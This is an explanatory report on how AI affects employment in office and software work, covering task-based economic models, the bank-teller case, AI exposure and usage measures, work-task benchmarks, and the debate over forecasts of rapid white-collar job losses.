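# AI and office jobs: the evidence on employment and the case for and against automating routine work

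## How automating tasks changes the demand for workers

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do many of the tasks in office and software jobs, such as answering customers' emails, copying figures from invoices into accounts, drafting letters and writing code. Economists, employers and the companies that build these systems disagree about whether the people in those jobs will lose them, do them faster or move to other work. Much of the disagreement depends on a few ideas about how the demand for workers changes when a machine takes over part of their work. Economists developed most of these ideas by studying earlier machines, from the power loom to the office computer.

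### Tasks, jobs and routine work

A task is one kind of work, such as checking an invoice, and a job is a bundle of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. The economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu, quoted in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026), write that "AI can automate a task inside a job without automating the entire job." Forecasts that ignore this difference can be badly wrong. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton told a Toronto conference that people should stop training radiologists, because software would read scans better than they could within five years, or perhaps ten. According to the same article, the American College of Radiology lists more than 500 AI imaging products with US regulatory clearance, yet hospitals are short of radiologists. An ageing population explains some of the shortage, but reading scans is also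 only one of a radiologist's tasks. Radiologists also check each finding against the patient's history, judge how urgent it is, tell people about it and sign the report.

When some of a job's tasks are automated, the job survives in some form if the remaining tasks need a person. A job can be automated entirely if it consists of one task, or of several that the same machine can do, and data entry is close to being such a job.

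Routine office work means clerical and administrative tasks that follow set procedures, such as data entry, scheduling, claims handling and standard correspondence. In economics, "routine" has a stricter meaning, which goes back to Autor, Levy and Murnane's 2003 paper *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules, regardless of how easy people found it. Driving through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque counted as nonroutine because nobody could write down the rules for either. Their examples of routine mental work were record-keeping, calculation and repetitive customer service such as a bank teller's. They classed medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling and managing people as nonroutine. They expected computers to replace workers in routine tasks and to make workers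 in nonroutine tasks more productive.

To test this, Autor and colleagues matched official descriptions of American jobs to census and survey records from 1960 to 1998, and ranked jobs by how much routine mental work each contained. The average worker was at the 50th percentile of that ranking in 1960 (by construction), about the 53rd in 1970 and the 44th in 1998. Among women, who held most clerical jobs, the drop after 1970 was steeper, from about the 58th percentile to the 42nd. The shift was concentrated in the industries that adopted computers fastest, and it was small and statistically insignificant in the 1960s, before computers had spread. This is a correlation, but the timing and location of the shift are consistent with computers causing it. They also found that much of the change happened within occupations whose titles stayed the same, so a count of job titles would miss it.

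A limit on programming kept the rest of office work safe. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, Autor (2014) argued that this was the central obstacle to automation, because people do many things by tacit knowledge and a programmer can only automate what somebody can spell out.

Language models learn from examples, so nobody has to write a rule for telling a burst pipe from a slow leak, or for wording a refusal without infuriating the customer. Developers train a model on a vast amount of text, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts well what comes next, and then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers. If the examples contain the pattern, the model can learn it, even if the clerks who produced them couldn't have explained what they were doing. Language models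 can also process claims that arrive as letters, which a person had to handle when claims software accepted only forms with fixed fields.

Autor and colleagues had seen the possibility, but in a footnote they set neural networks aside as having played little part in the computer revolution so far. That was fair in 2003, but their dividing line no longer holds. They classed legal writing as protected from automation, and it is the kind of thing that a system trained on text now produces. The rule-bound steps of routine office work could be automated decades ago, but a person was often still needed for the untidy reading, sorting and replying in between, which can now be automated too.

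### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Economists now score occupations by their exposure, the share of their tasks that AI could do or speed up. A high score doesn't establish whether the jobs will disappear. Predicting that requires a model of how employers and customers will respond. The usual one comes from Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2019 article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. In models of this kind, making a product requires a set of tasks, and firms assign each task to people or machines, whichever costs less. When automation moves a task from people to machines, the demand for workers changes in up to three ways.

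The direct effect of automating a task is displacement. People lose the work through layoffs or reduced hiring, and the money that paid their wages goes to whoever owns the machine. The productivity effect works in the other direction. Production gets cheaper, so customers buy more of the product or spend what they save on something else, and demand grows for the tasks that people still do. Technology also creates new tasks for people, such as web design after the internet arrived and checking AI output today.

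These effects need not cancel out. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, automation on its own always lowers the labour share (the part of income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital), and it can lower the demand for labour even while it raises productivity. New tasks always raise both the labour share and the demand for labour. When they applied the model to American industries, they attributed the slower employment growth of the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with slower creation of new tasks and slower productivity growth. They inferred the new tasks from industry data rather than counting them, so the contribution of each factor is an estimate. Still, the results are evidence that the forces offsetting displacement can be too weak to keep up with it for decades.

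In this model, a system barely good enough to replace a call-centre agent can be worse for workers as a whole than a much better one. If a firm pays $100 in wages for a task and a machine can do it for $95, workers lose $100 of work, but the firm saves only $5 that can go towards cutting prices and creating demand elsewhere. If the machine does the task for $10, workers lose the same $100, but the savings are $90. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the first case "so-so automation".

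In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson sort technological change into five kinds. They consider only the kind that creates new tasks unambiguously good for workers, which excludes technology that makes existing workers more productive.

### Why helping workers can also reduce their number

In this debate, automation means that AI does a task in place of a person. Augmentation, which some economists call complementary use, means that AI helps a person who still does the task. Augmentation can still reduce employment.

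*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the economy up to 2030. The Anthropic Institute, which published the paper, has a commercial stake in the subject because its parent company sells AI models. In the model, AI lowers the cost of a task, such as reviewing a contract, by the same amount whether it does the review or speeds up the lawyer. Under automation, the lawyer loses the whole wage for that review to the AI. Under augmentation, the lawyer still does the review but spends less time on it, so the firm needs fewer lawyer-hours unless clients want correspondingly more reviews. The baseline assumes that the lower cost raises demand enough to use about half of the time saved, and the task no longer needs the other half. Korinek and colleagues note that published estimates of the parameter behind this assumption range from below one to above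 one, and that at one or above the task would need no less labour than before.

How automating tasks changes the demand for workers depends heavily on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one percent.

A firm employs ten clerks to handle claims for insurers. Each clerk works 40 hours a week and spends half an hour on each claim, so the ten of them handle 800 claims a week. The firm then introduces an AI system that reads the documents and drafts the decision, which cuts the time per claim by 30 percent, to 21 minutes. A clerk still decides every claim, so this is augmentation. The firm now needs only seven clerks to handle the same 800 claims.

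But suppose it passes the whole saving on, and its price also falls to 0.7 of the old level. If the elasticity of demand is a constant e, the number of claims grows by a factor of 0.7^(−e). Each claim takes 0.7 of the old time, so total hours change by a factor of 0.7 × 0.7^(−e), and the number of clerks becomes

10 × 0.7^(1−e).

| Elasticity of demand (e) | Claims per week | Hours per week | Clerks |
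|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 280 | 7.0 |
| 0.5 | 956 | 335 | 8.4 |
| 1 | 1,143 | 400 | 10.0 |
| 1.5 | 1,366 | 478 | 12.0 |

The same software, with the same gain per clerk, removes three jobs or adds two, depending on how much demand responds to a lower price. Employment falls if the price elasticity of demand is below one and rises if it is above one. A trial that measures only how much faster the clerks work can't show which will happen at the firm.

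The assumption of full pass-through favours the clerks. If the firm keeps the saving as profit, demand doesn't change and seven clerks remain whatever the elasticity. If wages make up only half of the price, a 30 percent saving on labour lowers the price by just 15 percent, and demand would need an elasticity of about 2.2 to keep all ten in work. The price falls even less at an insurer that employs its own claims clerks. If claims handling accounts for 5 percent of the premium, the saving takes 1.5 percent off the price of a policy, and even at an elasticity of 1.5 the insurer ends up with a little over seven clerks. Cheaper claims handling doesn't increase the number of car accidents either. A good deal of routine office work is a similarly small part of the cost of a larger product, which is a reason to doubt that lower prices alone will preserve those jobs. New tasks could still change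 the number of workers needed, for instance if a regulator requires a person to audit the AI's decisions.

Very elastic demand does happen. Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, gives the case of the power loom, which over the nineteenth century automated 98 percent of the labour in a yard of cloth. For weaving jobs merely to hold steady, output had to rise fiftyfold, and the number of factory weavers in fact grew. (The count is of factory jobs, so it leaves out the handloom weavers whom the factories ruined.)

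The effect of automation on pay depends on which tasks it removes, and pay can rise even as the number of workers falls. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares two clerical occupations that went through the same computerisation. Accounting clerks lost the simpler part of their work. Their remaining tasks required more expertise, and their wages rose while their numbers fell. For inventory clerks, computers took over the part that had required skill, so more people could do the job, and it paid less.

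### Bank tellers and the cash machine

Bank tellers are the best-known case of computerised clerical work, and people on both sides of the AI argument cite them. Banks began to install automated teller machines (ATMs) in the 1970s and added them rapidly from the mid-1990s. The machines took over tellers' most common tasks, paying out cash and accepting deposits. Yet the number of teller jobs grew from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 by 2010, according to a case study from the University of Michigan's Ford School.

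Bessen's explanation is the productivity effect. ATMs made a branch cheaper to run, and the average urban branch went from 20 tellers in 1988 to 13 in 2004. Banks competing for customers opened more branches, 43 percent more in urban areas. The remaining tellers spent less time counting cash and more time dealing with customers and selling them financial products.

The figures show that new urban branches made up for most, but not all, of the lost teller jobs, which is a weaker claim than people usually base on them. Ten branches with 20 tellers each make 200 jobs, while 14.3 branches with 13 each make 186. ATMs also did not cause all of the new branches, because states were relaxing their limits on branching in the 1980s and 1990s, as the economics blog Conversable Economist (2015) notes. If teller employment was "broadly stable" from 1980 to 2010, as an August commentary in Fortune (2026)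 says, then most of the doubling since 1970 came before ATMs were common.

Teller employment did eventually fall. The US government's *Occupational Employment and Wages* reports put the number of tellers at 526,750 in 2002, 607,960 in May 2007 and 544,150 in May 2011. By 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 339,200, about 44 percent below the 2007 figure. The financial crisis probably explains some of the early fall, but not a decline that continued for so long afterwards. The number of branches also fell. *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches* (Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan, 2025) describes it shrinking rapidly over the past decade after nearly half a century of growth.

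The essayist David Oks, whose argument Fortune (2026) reported in May, attributes the loss of bank teller jobs to mobile banking. The ATM automated one task inside the branch and made branches cheaper to run, whereas mobile banking let customers do without the branch. Oks concludes that "paradigm replacement, not task automation" displaces workers. That seems too strong as a general law, because the ATM did cut tellers per branch by a third, and only the opening of new branches offset the cut. But he does identify a gap in the claims-clerk formula, which assumes that customers still want the same service and merely pay less for it. If policyholders' own AI systems one day settle claims directly with the insurer's, the price of a clerk's time will hardly matter.

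Both pressures now reduce demand for tellers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects online banking to keep reducing branch visits, and video kiosks and more capable ATMs to reduce the number of tellers in each remaining branch. It projects that the number of tellers will fall another 13 percent, to 294,500 in 2035.

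## Which office and software tasks AI does now

The claims-clerk example assumed that AI cuts the time per claim by 30 percent. In a real office, the saving depends on which tasks AI can do and how often people actually give them to it. Estimates of what AI could do are far higher than estimates of how much people use it. American office and administrative jobs score 90 percent on the best-known measure of what AI could speed up, while American workers spend around 5 percent of their hours using it.

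### Exposure and observed exposure

The most widely used exposure scores come from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues. Eloundou worked at OpenAI, which sells the kind of model the paper assessed. The paper uses O\*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes with no loss of quality, 0.5 if the model would need extra software built on top of it to do so, and 0 otherwise. Human raters and GPT-4 assigned the scores from written task descriptions, without observing anyone at work.

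In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced a second measure called "observed exposure." It combines the 2023 scores with records of what people use Claude for. A task counts only if the raters thought AI could speed it up and it appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. A task that counts gets full weight if people have automated it and half weight if Claude only helps them with it. An occupation's observed exposure is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes.

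Here is how both measures would work for one of the claims clerks, with invented hours and ratings.

| Task | Hours per week | Exposure score | Use of Claude | Observed weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading claim documents and extracting the details | 14 | 1 | Automated | 1 |
| Writing to policyholders | 10 | 1 | Augmenting | 0.5 |
| Looking up policies and updating the insurer's records | 8 | 0.5 | Too rare to count | 0 |
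| Handling paper post and meeting claimants | 8 | 0 | None | 0 |

Weighted by hours, the clerk's exposure is (14 + 10 + 0.5 × 8) / 40, or 70 percent. Observed exposure is (14 + 0.5 × 10) / 40, or about 48 percent.

The exposure score doesn't distinguish between speeding up a task and taking it over. The clerk would save 16 hours a week if AI only halved the time for the first three tasks, and 32 if it took them over completely. The exposure score is 70 percent in both cases, because the raters asked only whether AI could make a task at least twice as fast.

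When Massenkoff and McCrory applied their measure to the whole American economy, computer programmers had the highest coverage, at 75 percent of their work. Customer service representatives came second, and data entry keyers were also in the top ten, at 67 percent. About 30 percent of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had no coverage at all. Even in the occupations where people use AI most, use was well short of what the raters had thought possible. Computer and mathematical occupations scored 94 percent for exposure but 33 percent for observed exposure.

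That gap comes partly from the limits of the models and partly from legal restrictions, missing software connections and the need for a person to check the work. For example, the raters scored authorising drug refills for pharmacies as fully feasible, but Massenkoff and McCrory had not seen anybody use Claude for it. The ratings did identify where people would use AI, since 97 percent of the tasks the two researchers observed were ones the raters had thought feasible. But the scores reflect the models of early 2023, which could not work through a long assignment on a computer as current agents can, so some of the zeros and halves are probably too low by now.

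Observed exposure has different blind spots. It leaves out other companies' models, so an office that uses only ChatGPT isn't counted. It also measures how many kinds of task people use Claude for, not how much of the work they do with it, a distinction Meng and Chen (2026) stress in *How Much Labour Displacement*. The 67 percent figure for data entry keyers therefore doesn't mean two-thirds of their hours. A task can count as covered even when only a small fraction of the people who do it use Claude.

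Using a model for a task also doesn't mean the model did it well. In January 2026, Anthropic recalculated the coverage of each occupation, weighting each task by how often Claude succeeded at it and how much it mattered to the job. Data entry keyers still had high coverage, and Claude was proficient in large parts of their work. In general, Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer.

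### What counts as automating

The half weight in observed exposure depends on Anthropic's classification of use, which is coarser than it sounds. A conversation counts as automating if the person gives Claude a whole task and takes the result, or does little more than pass back error messages for Claude to fix. It counts as augmenting if the person and Claude take turns working on a draft, or if the person asks Claude to explain something or check something they wrote.

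Companies can connect their own software to Anthropic's Claude through an application programming interface (API), so that a program sends the requests instead of a person typing in a chat window. In September 2025 Anthropic classified 77 percent of business use through the API as automation, compared with about 50 percent of use on its chat site. Office and administrative tasks also made up a larger share of API use than of chat use, so data from chats alone would understate how much clerical work is being automated.

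People also delegate more when the product is designed for it. In its Economic Index report of June 2026, Anthropic compared its chat products with Claude Code, a tool in which the model works through a job by itself. Chats that produced a blog post or article took a median of 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while similar requests in Claude Code took a median of one instruction.

The classification is based only on the conversation with the AI, so a clerk who asks for a letter in one line and then spends twenty minutes rewriting it alone still counts as automating the task.

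### Tests on real assignments

A more direct approach is to give models actual work and have people who know the trade judge the results. OpenAI did this with GDPval, a test it published in September 2025. It covers 44 occupations, including software developers, lawyers, order clerks and medical secretaries. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, each with a finished product such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a care plan. The model gets the request and any accompanying files. Other professionals from the same occupation then compare its product with a human expert's, without knowing which is which.

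The score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work wins or ties. At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at just under 48 percent, while OpenAI's own GPT-5 scored 39 percent. OpenAI reported 71 percent for GPT-5.2 that December and 83 percent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

On a well-specified assignment, models now usually match or beat an experienced professional. But whoever wrote the assignment had already decided what the client needed and gathered the right files. In an office, that is often the slow part, and so is finding out partway through that the client meant something else. A win rate also doesn't distinguish a clumsy paragraph from an error that would lose the client.

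The Remote Labor Index tests AI on whole freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, published it in October 2025. They collected 240 completed freelance projects, each with its original brief, input files and finished work. The median project had taken the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's.

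The best agent at the launch, Manus, produced passing work on 2.5 percent of the projects. Many failures were crude, such as corrupt files, half-finished work and videos far shorter than the client had ordered.

Models tied with experts on nearly half of GDPval's tasks but failed almost all of the freelance projects, in tests within two months of each other. The gap arose because the freelance projects are longer, and one missing part makes the whole project fail. Many also involve animation, architecture, product design or games, where an agent has to look at or listen to its own output to notice errors. Few involve routine office work, so the 2.5 percent success rate is weak evidence about claims handling or bookkeeping. It is also a score for the agents of autumn 2025. GDPval scores rose so much in the following six months that the score should not be treated as a measure of what agents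 can do in December 2026.

### Software and research at AI companies

AI use is probably most advanced in software development, especially at AI companies. Their engineers know the tools well and can spend heavily on them, so figures from these companies show roughly what is possible today rather than what is typical.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75 percent of the company's new code, up from 50 percent the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives a figure of 80 percent for Anthropic. The share seems to be lower elsewhere. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, surveyed 1,149 technology professionals, who estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42 percent of their code in 2025.

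Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported in October 2026 that about 88 percent of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. That is compatible with Pichai's 75 percent, which is a share of the code rather than of the work. An engineer may type none of the code for a change but still tell an agent what to do, read the result and send it back twice.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, with no human help, up from 23 percent in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 percent. The kind of task mattered more than the length. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at watching training runs for problems,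 but only 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, not all research tasks. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed what they assign, so part of the doubling could come from people learning what to ask for. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that, in interviews, researchers still criticised the agents' judgment and complained of "AI slop".

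Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February, The Rundown AI reports. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised, so the figure is not comparable with OpenAI's 46 percent. Claude also produced some of the ratings behind the estimate. Outsiders can check little of this. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had unusual access to the company while preparing *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

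AI now writes much of the code in software work, but people still do much of the deciding and checking. Checking takes more of their time as agents write more. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half of their working week to read everything their agents produced. Chen and Stratton (2026) found the same problem outside the AI companies in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, which followed 718 firms as they adopted coding assistants and agents. Coding became more productive, but with agents, reviews took longer and more of the code came back for revision, so the output of finished software rose less than coding productivity.

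### How much people use AI at work

Meng and Chen cite surveys from late 2024 to mid-2026 in which employed Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI for 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their working time, or about 100 to 150 minutes of a 40-hour week. Workers reported saving 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours, or 34 to 53 minutes a week. These savings are far below the 30 percent in the claims-clerk example, but they are averaged over all workers, including bus drivers and people who have never used a chatbot.

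More than 40 percent of employed people use AI at work, according to a household survey cited in SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a Stanford University policy brief. If these people account for all of the 6.3 percent of work time spent using AI, they use it for roughly 15 percent of their own work time, or about six hours a week.

Surveys of time use record the hours that people spend with AI, so they miss work that software sends to a model automatically. If an insurer's software runs 5,000 claims through a model overnight, for example, no worker has spent any time using AI. This kind of automated use is the most likely to replace clerical labour, and these surveys are worst at detecting it.

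Estimates of how many firms use AI vary even more. The US Census Bureau's regular business survey puts the share at about 20 percent, while Ramp, a business expense company, finds that more than half of its customers pay for AI. SIEPR attributes most of the gap to differences in sampling and counting. Ramp acknowledges that its customers, who lean towards technology firms, are not a representative sample. The Census Bureau samples businesses nationally and gives each the same weight, so its figure mainly reflects small businesses, which are the majority.

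Counting firms rather than workers can greatly change the measured rate of AI use. If a town has one employer of 900 people that uses AI and nine shops of ten people each that don't, 10 percent of its firms use AI, but 91 percent of its workers are at a firm that does. According to a Federal Reserve review described in the Stanford brief, the surveys differ much less when weighted by employment, and there are good reasons to prefer the Census Bureau's lower figures for the share of firms.

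The wording of the question also affects the results. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services. A manager might reasonably have answered no even if the accounts department drafted all its emails with ChatGPT. The Bureau now asks about any use, but firms that answer yes still vary widely in how much they use AI. Most firms that have adopted it use it in only one or two functions, or lightly across several, and few have built it into the whole business.

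### The tasks people hand over most and least

The best recent evidence on particular office tasks is Anthropic's June 2026 report, which sorts conversations by what Claude produced. Of the work-related conversations in its chat and office products, 20 percent produced a document or report, 9 percent an explanation, 7 percent an email draft, and 6 percent analyses and summaries. These are shares of conversations, so a short email counts as much as a long report.

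The same report rates how much each kind of output leaves for Claude to decide. Calculations, translations and short answers rank lowest, while websites, games and presentations rank highest. People can still hand over the whole of a low-rated task, such as translating a contract, where the original text leaves little to decide.

Requests through the API include more routine work. Massenkoff and McCrory found that these requests increasingly involve the main tasks of customer service representatives. They also found significant automation of the central task of data entry keyers, which is reading source documents and typing in what they contain. So people at a desk mostly ask AI to write, while firms that build it into their own systems also have it answer customers and enter data.

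There is less evidence on the tasks people are least likely to give to AI, since usage records contain only what people ask for. Managing other people appears to be one of these tasks. Managers made up 23 percent of the Claude users in a survey Anthropic linked to its usage data, but management tasks accounted for only 4 percent of sessions. The managers seem to use Claude for other parts of their jobs, such as writing. Many respondents, especially experienced ones, also named judgment and management as things AI still lacks.

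## The forecast of fast and large job losses in office work

Some AI executives and economists expect AI to put a large share of office workers out of work within a few years. People still use it for only a small part of their working time, but these forecasters base their prediction on how quickly the models are improving. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls them "the alarmed" and sets out their three premises: that within about a decade AI will be able to do the vast majority of tasks in most white-collar professions, that employers will prefer it to people and lay off large numbers of workers, and that new jobs will not make up for enough of the losses. If any of these premises is badly wrong, most office workers will keep their jobs or find others.

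### Amodei's forecast and its revisions

The best-known version of this forecast comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In a May 2025 interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. He repeated the jobs forecast in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, and agreed that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet. In one passage he wrote of AI displacing half of the jobs and in another of half being "disrupted", which is a weaker claim because a disrupted job may still exist.

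The essay uses farming to describe the stages of automation. Machines first made farmers faster, then took over parts of the work. At that stage farmers' wages rose, and perhaps their numbers too. Even when machines do 90 percent of a job, a person can do ten times as much of the remaining 10 percent. In the last stage machines did almost everything, farm employment collapsed, and people moved to factories and later to offices. Amodei would "bet pretty strongly against" AI turning out so well, because he doubts that displaced workers will have other work to move into.

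In May 2026 Amodei sounded more hopeful. Sharing a stage with Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, he said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, the other 10 percent "expands to be 100% of what people do". He was invoking Jevons' paradox, the nineteenth-century observation that coal consumption rose as steam engines became more efficient. His argument repeats the second stage from the January essay, including the 90 percent figure, though *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) treated it as a change of narrative. Amodei added that AI's speed could still cause "big disruption". In the second stage, sales have to grow tenfold just to keep the same number of people in work, and weaving jobs also depended on a huge rise in demand after the power loom.

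By June Amodei was emphasising the danger again. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote of "a decent possibility" of lasting job loss that "may be an intrinsic property of the technology". He denied trying to be a "prophet of doom" and said he wanted to give governments and companies time to adapt. He offered no new percentage or date. Anthropic's policy proposals, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, cover unemployment of roughly 5 percent, 10 percent or an unprecedented level, but Anthropic does not say which is most likely. In December Amodei said that job risks might limit how fast the United States deploys AI, though he opposed a unilateral pause by the US AI industry, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* (2026).

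The May 2025 forecast, which runs until May 2030, is therefore still the one that anyone can check. Lichtenberg reported in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath* (2026) that unemployment was 4.2 percent in June 2026. Peter McCrory, Anthropic’s head of economics, sees no significant effect of AI on the American labour market so far and doesn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year.

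Amodei gave no calculation for his numbers in the interview, but simple arithmetic shows what they would require. The American labour force is about 170 million people, so a rise in unemployment from 4.2 to 10 percent would put about 10 million more people out of work. If they all came from the lost half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and none found other work or stopped looking, there would have to be about 20 million such jobs before the losses. For 20 percent unemployment, there would have to be about 54 million, equal to nearly a third of the labour force. The top of Amodei's range only makes sense if the losses spread far beyond entry-level office work. They do spread in the Anthropic Institute's scenario model for 2030, which Jassem (2026) summarises in the headline *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*.

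Employment statistics so far show no large job losses, but a contributor to *What if labor becomes unnecessary* (2026) argues that companies' investment in AI may already have locked in a transformation that will appear in the figures only later. That may be true, but it would be equally consistent with whatever the figures had shown so far, so it can't count as evidence for the forecast.

### Whether AI will soon do most office tasks

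Amodei bases the first premise on the trend in AI progress. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as saying that if exponential progress continues, which is "not certain", AI will be better than people "at essentially everything" within a few years. The economist Anton Korinek and his coauthor Juelfs make a more general argument in *Preparing for the Non-Existent Future of Work* (2023). They argue that the brain takes in inputs and computes outputs, as a computer does, even when the task involves creativity or emotional intelligence. If so, no office task is permanently out of a machine's reach, but this doesn't show when a machine will be able to do a given task, or at what cost.

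The most serious objection is that doing well on separate assignments doesn't amount to doing a job. Tawil reports that by March 2026 the best agent on the Remote Labor Index, the test built from freelance projects, was still completing only 4.17 percent of them. He also cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argues that deployed models don't update themselves from corrections as people do. A new claims clerk learns within weeks, mostly by being corrected, which garage pads its repair bills and which insurer wants a phone call before any refusal. A model picks up this kind of knowledge only if somebody writes it down for it.

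Amodei replies that AI companies close gaps like these by measuring what each model does badly, collecting tasks that show the weakness and training the next model on them. Early image generators drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, and people who thought this was a permanent limit were proved wrong within months. The steep rise in GDPval scores is consistent with his account. I find his reply more convincing for weaknesses that affect thousands of customers than for work that depends on the habits of one claims office, because no developer is going to collect training tasks for a single office.

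According to McCrory, Claude does not yet handle all the tasks of any occupation in the O\*NET database. The forecast could still be right, because software that only speeds people up can also cut jobs if sales don't grow enough, as in the claims-clerk example.

### Whether employers will switch quickly

The argument for fast adoption is mainly about cost. An AI system works at any hour and needs no health insurance, and the employer pays no payroll tax on it. According to Axios, Amodei and others fear that companies will stop creating new jobs, then stop replacing people who leave, and finally replace the staff they have. An October 2025 column in the Axios series *Behind the Curtain* reported that almost every company was planning to slow hiring and later to work with far fewer people. It also cited Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, who expects AI to replace "literally half" of white-collar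 workers. These are statements of intent, many of them from private conversations that outsiders can't check, and executives have a reason to tell investors that savings are coming.

However, companies have usually been slow to reorganise around a new technology. Tawil notes that factories took more than forty years to make full use of electricity, and today's offices have records scattered across dozens of old programs and no settled rule about who is liable for an AI system's mistakes.

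Amodei accepts that adoption takes time and says his forecast allows for it. He suspects that AI capable of most or all jobs will arrive in much less than five years, leaving employers the rest of that period to adopt it. He also expects start-ups to help slow companies adopt AI or, failing that, to take their customers. This is a good answer to the point about reorganising, since a new claims firm that starts with three clerks and a set of agents has nothing to reorganise. But the firm still has to win over insurers, who may be slow to switch. Any delay in the technology would also leave less of the five years for adoption.

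### Whether new work will appear in time

Korinek grants that automation has cost people their jobs many times before and that the economy adapted, according to UVA Darden's *The AI Takeoff and Future of Work*. The people who lost the jobs did not always adapt. The standard example is the power loom, which Bessen also uses as an example of automation with growing employment. More jobs in the mills were little help to a fifty-year-old weaver who had spent his life at a hand loom. Economic historians usually put the number of cotton hand-loom weavers in Britain at about 240,000 in the 1820s and a little over 40,000 by 1850. Tawil writes that their wages also fell sharply.

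The weavers lost one trade over roughly a generation, and Amodei gives several reasons to expect worse from AI. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law call for similar general abilities, so a graduate shut out of one could once have tried another, but AI is getting better at all three at once. It is also improving faster than people can retrain. And because it increasingly matches the range of human thinking, it should be good at many of the new tasks that would otherwise employ the people it displaces. He worries most about people with less intellectual ability, because AI seems to match the weaker performers in each field before the stronger ones, and retraining can't do much to raise ability.

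In his lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek argues that land was the scarce factor for most of history, that the Industrial Revolution made labour scarce instead, and that labour will stop being scarce if machines can reproduce it. Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) simulates how wages would respond to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can eventually do every task. In the baseline, the share of tasks that still need people falls to zero over 20 years. Wages grow slightly at first, then collapse before automation is complete. If the same process takes five years, wages collapse after about three.

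In one simulation, wages collapse early because displaced workers crowd into the tasks that machines can't do yet. Once there are more workers than those tasks require, the rest compete directly with machines, and no employer will pay them more than the machine costs. In another simulation, a long tail of tasks is hard to automate, and wages fall but later recover. The speed of automation is an assumption in all of these simulations, so they show how a collapse could happen but not how likely it is.

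Daniel Susskind, the economist who wrote *A World Without Work*, has a related worry. In a sentence Tawil quotes, he says that "there might not be enough demand to provide employment for everyone who wants it." Training or moving can help displaced workers who can't get existing jobs because they lack the skills or live in the wrong place, but retraining would not solve a lack of demand for workers.

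Critics dispute the assumption that AI will do everything. *Getting Korea's Narrative Right* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, responds to a similar model by the economist Pascual Restrepo and calls full automation an implausible limiting case. This objection is strong against the baseline simulation but weaker against the one with the long tail, where wages collapse for a time even though some tasks always need people.

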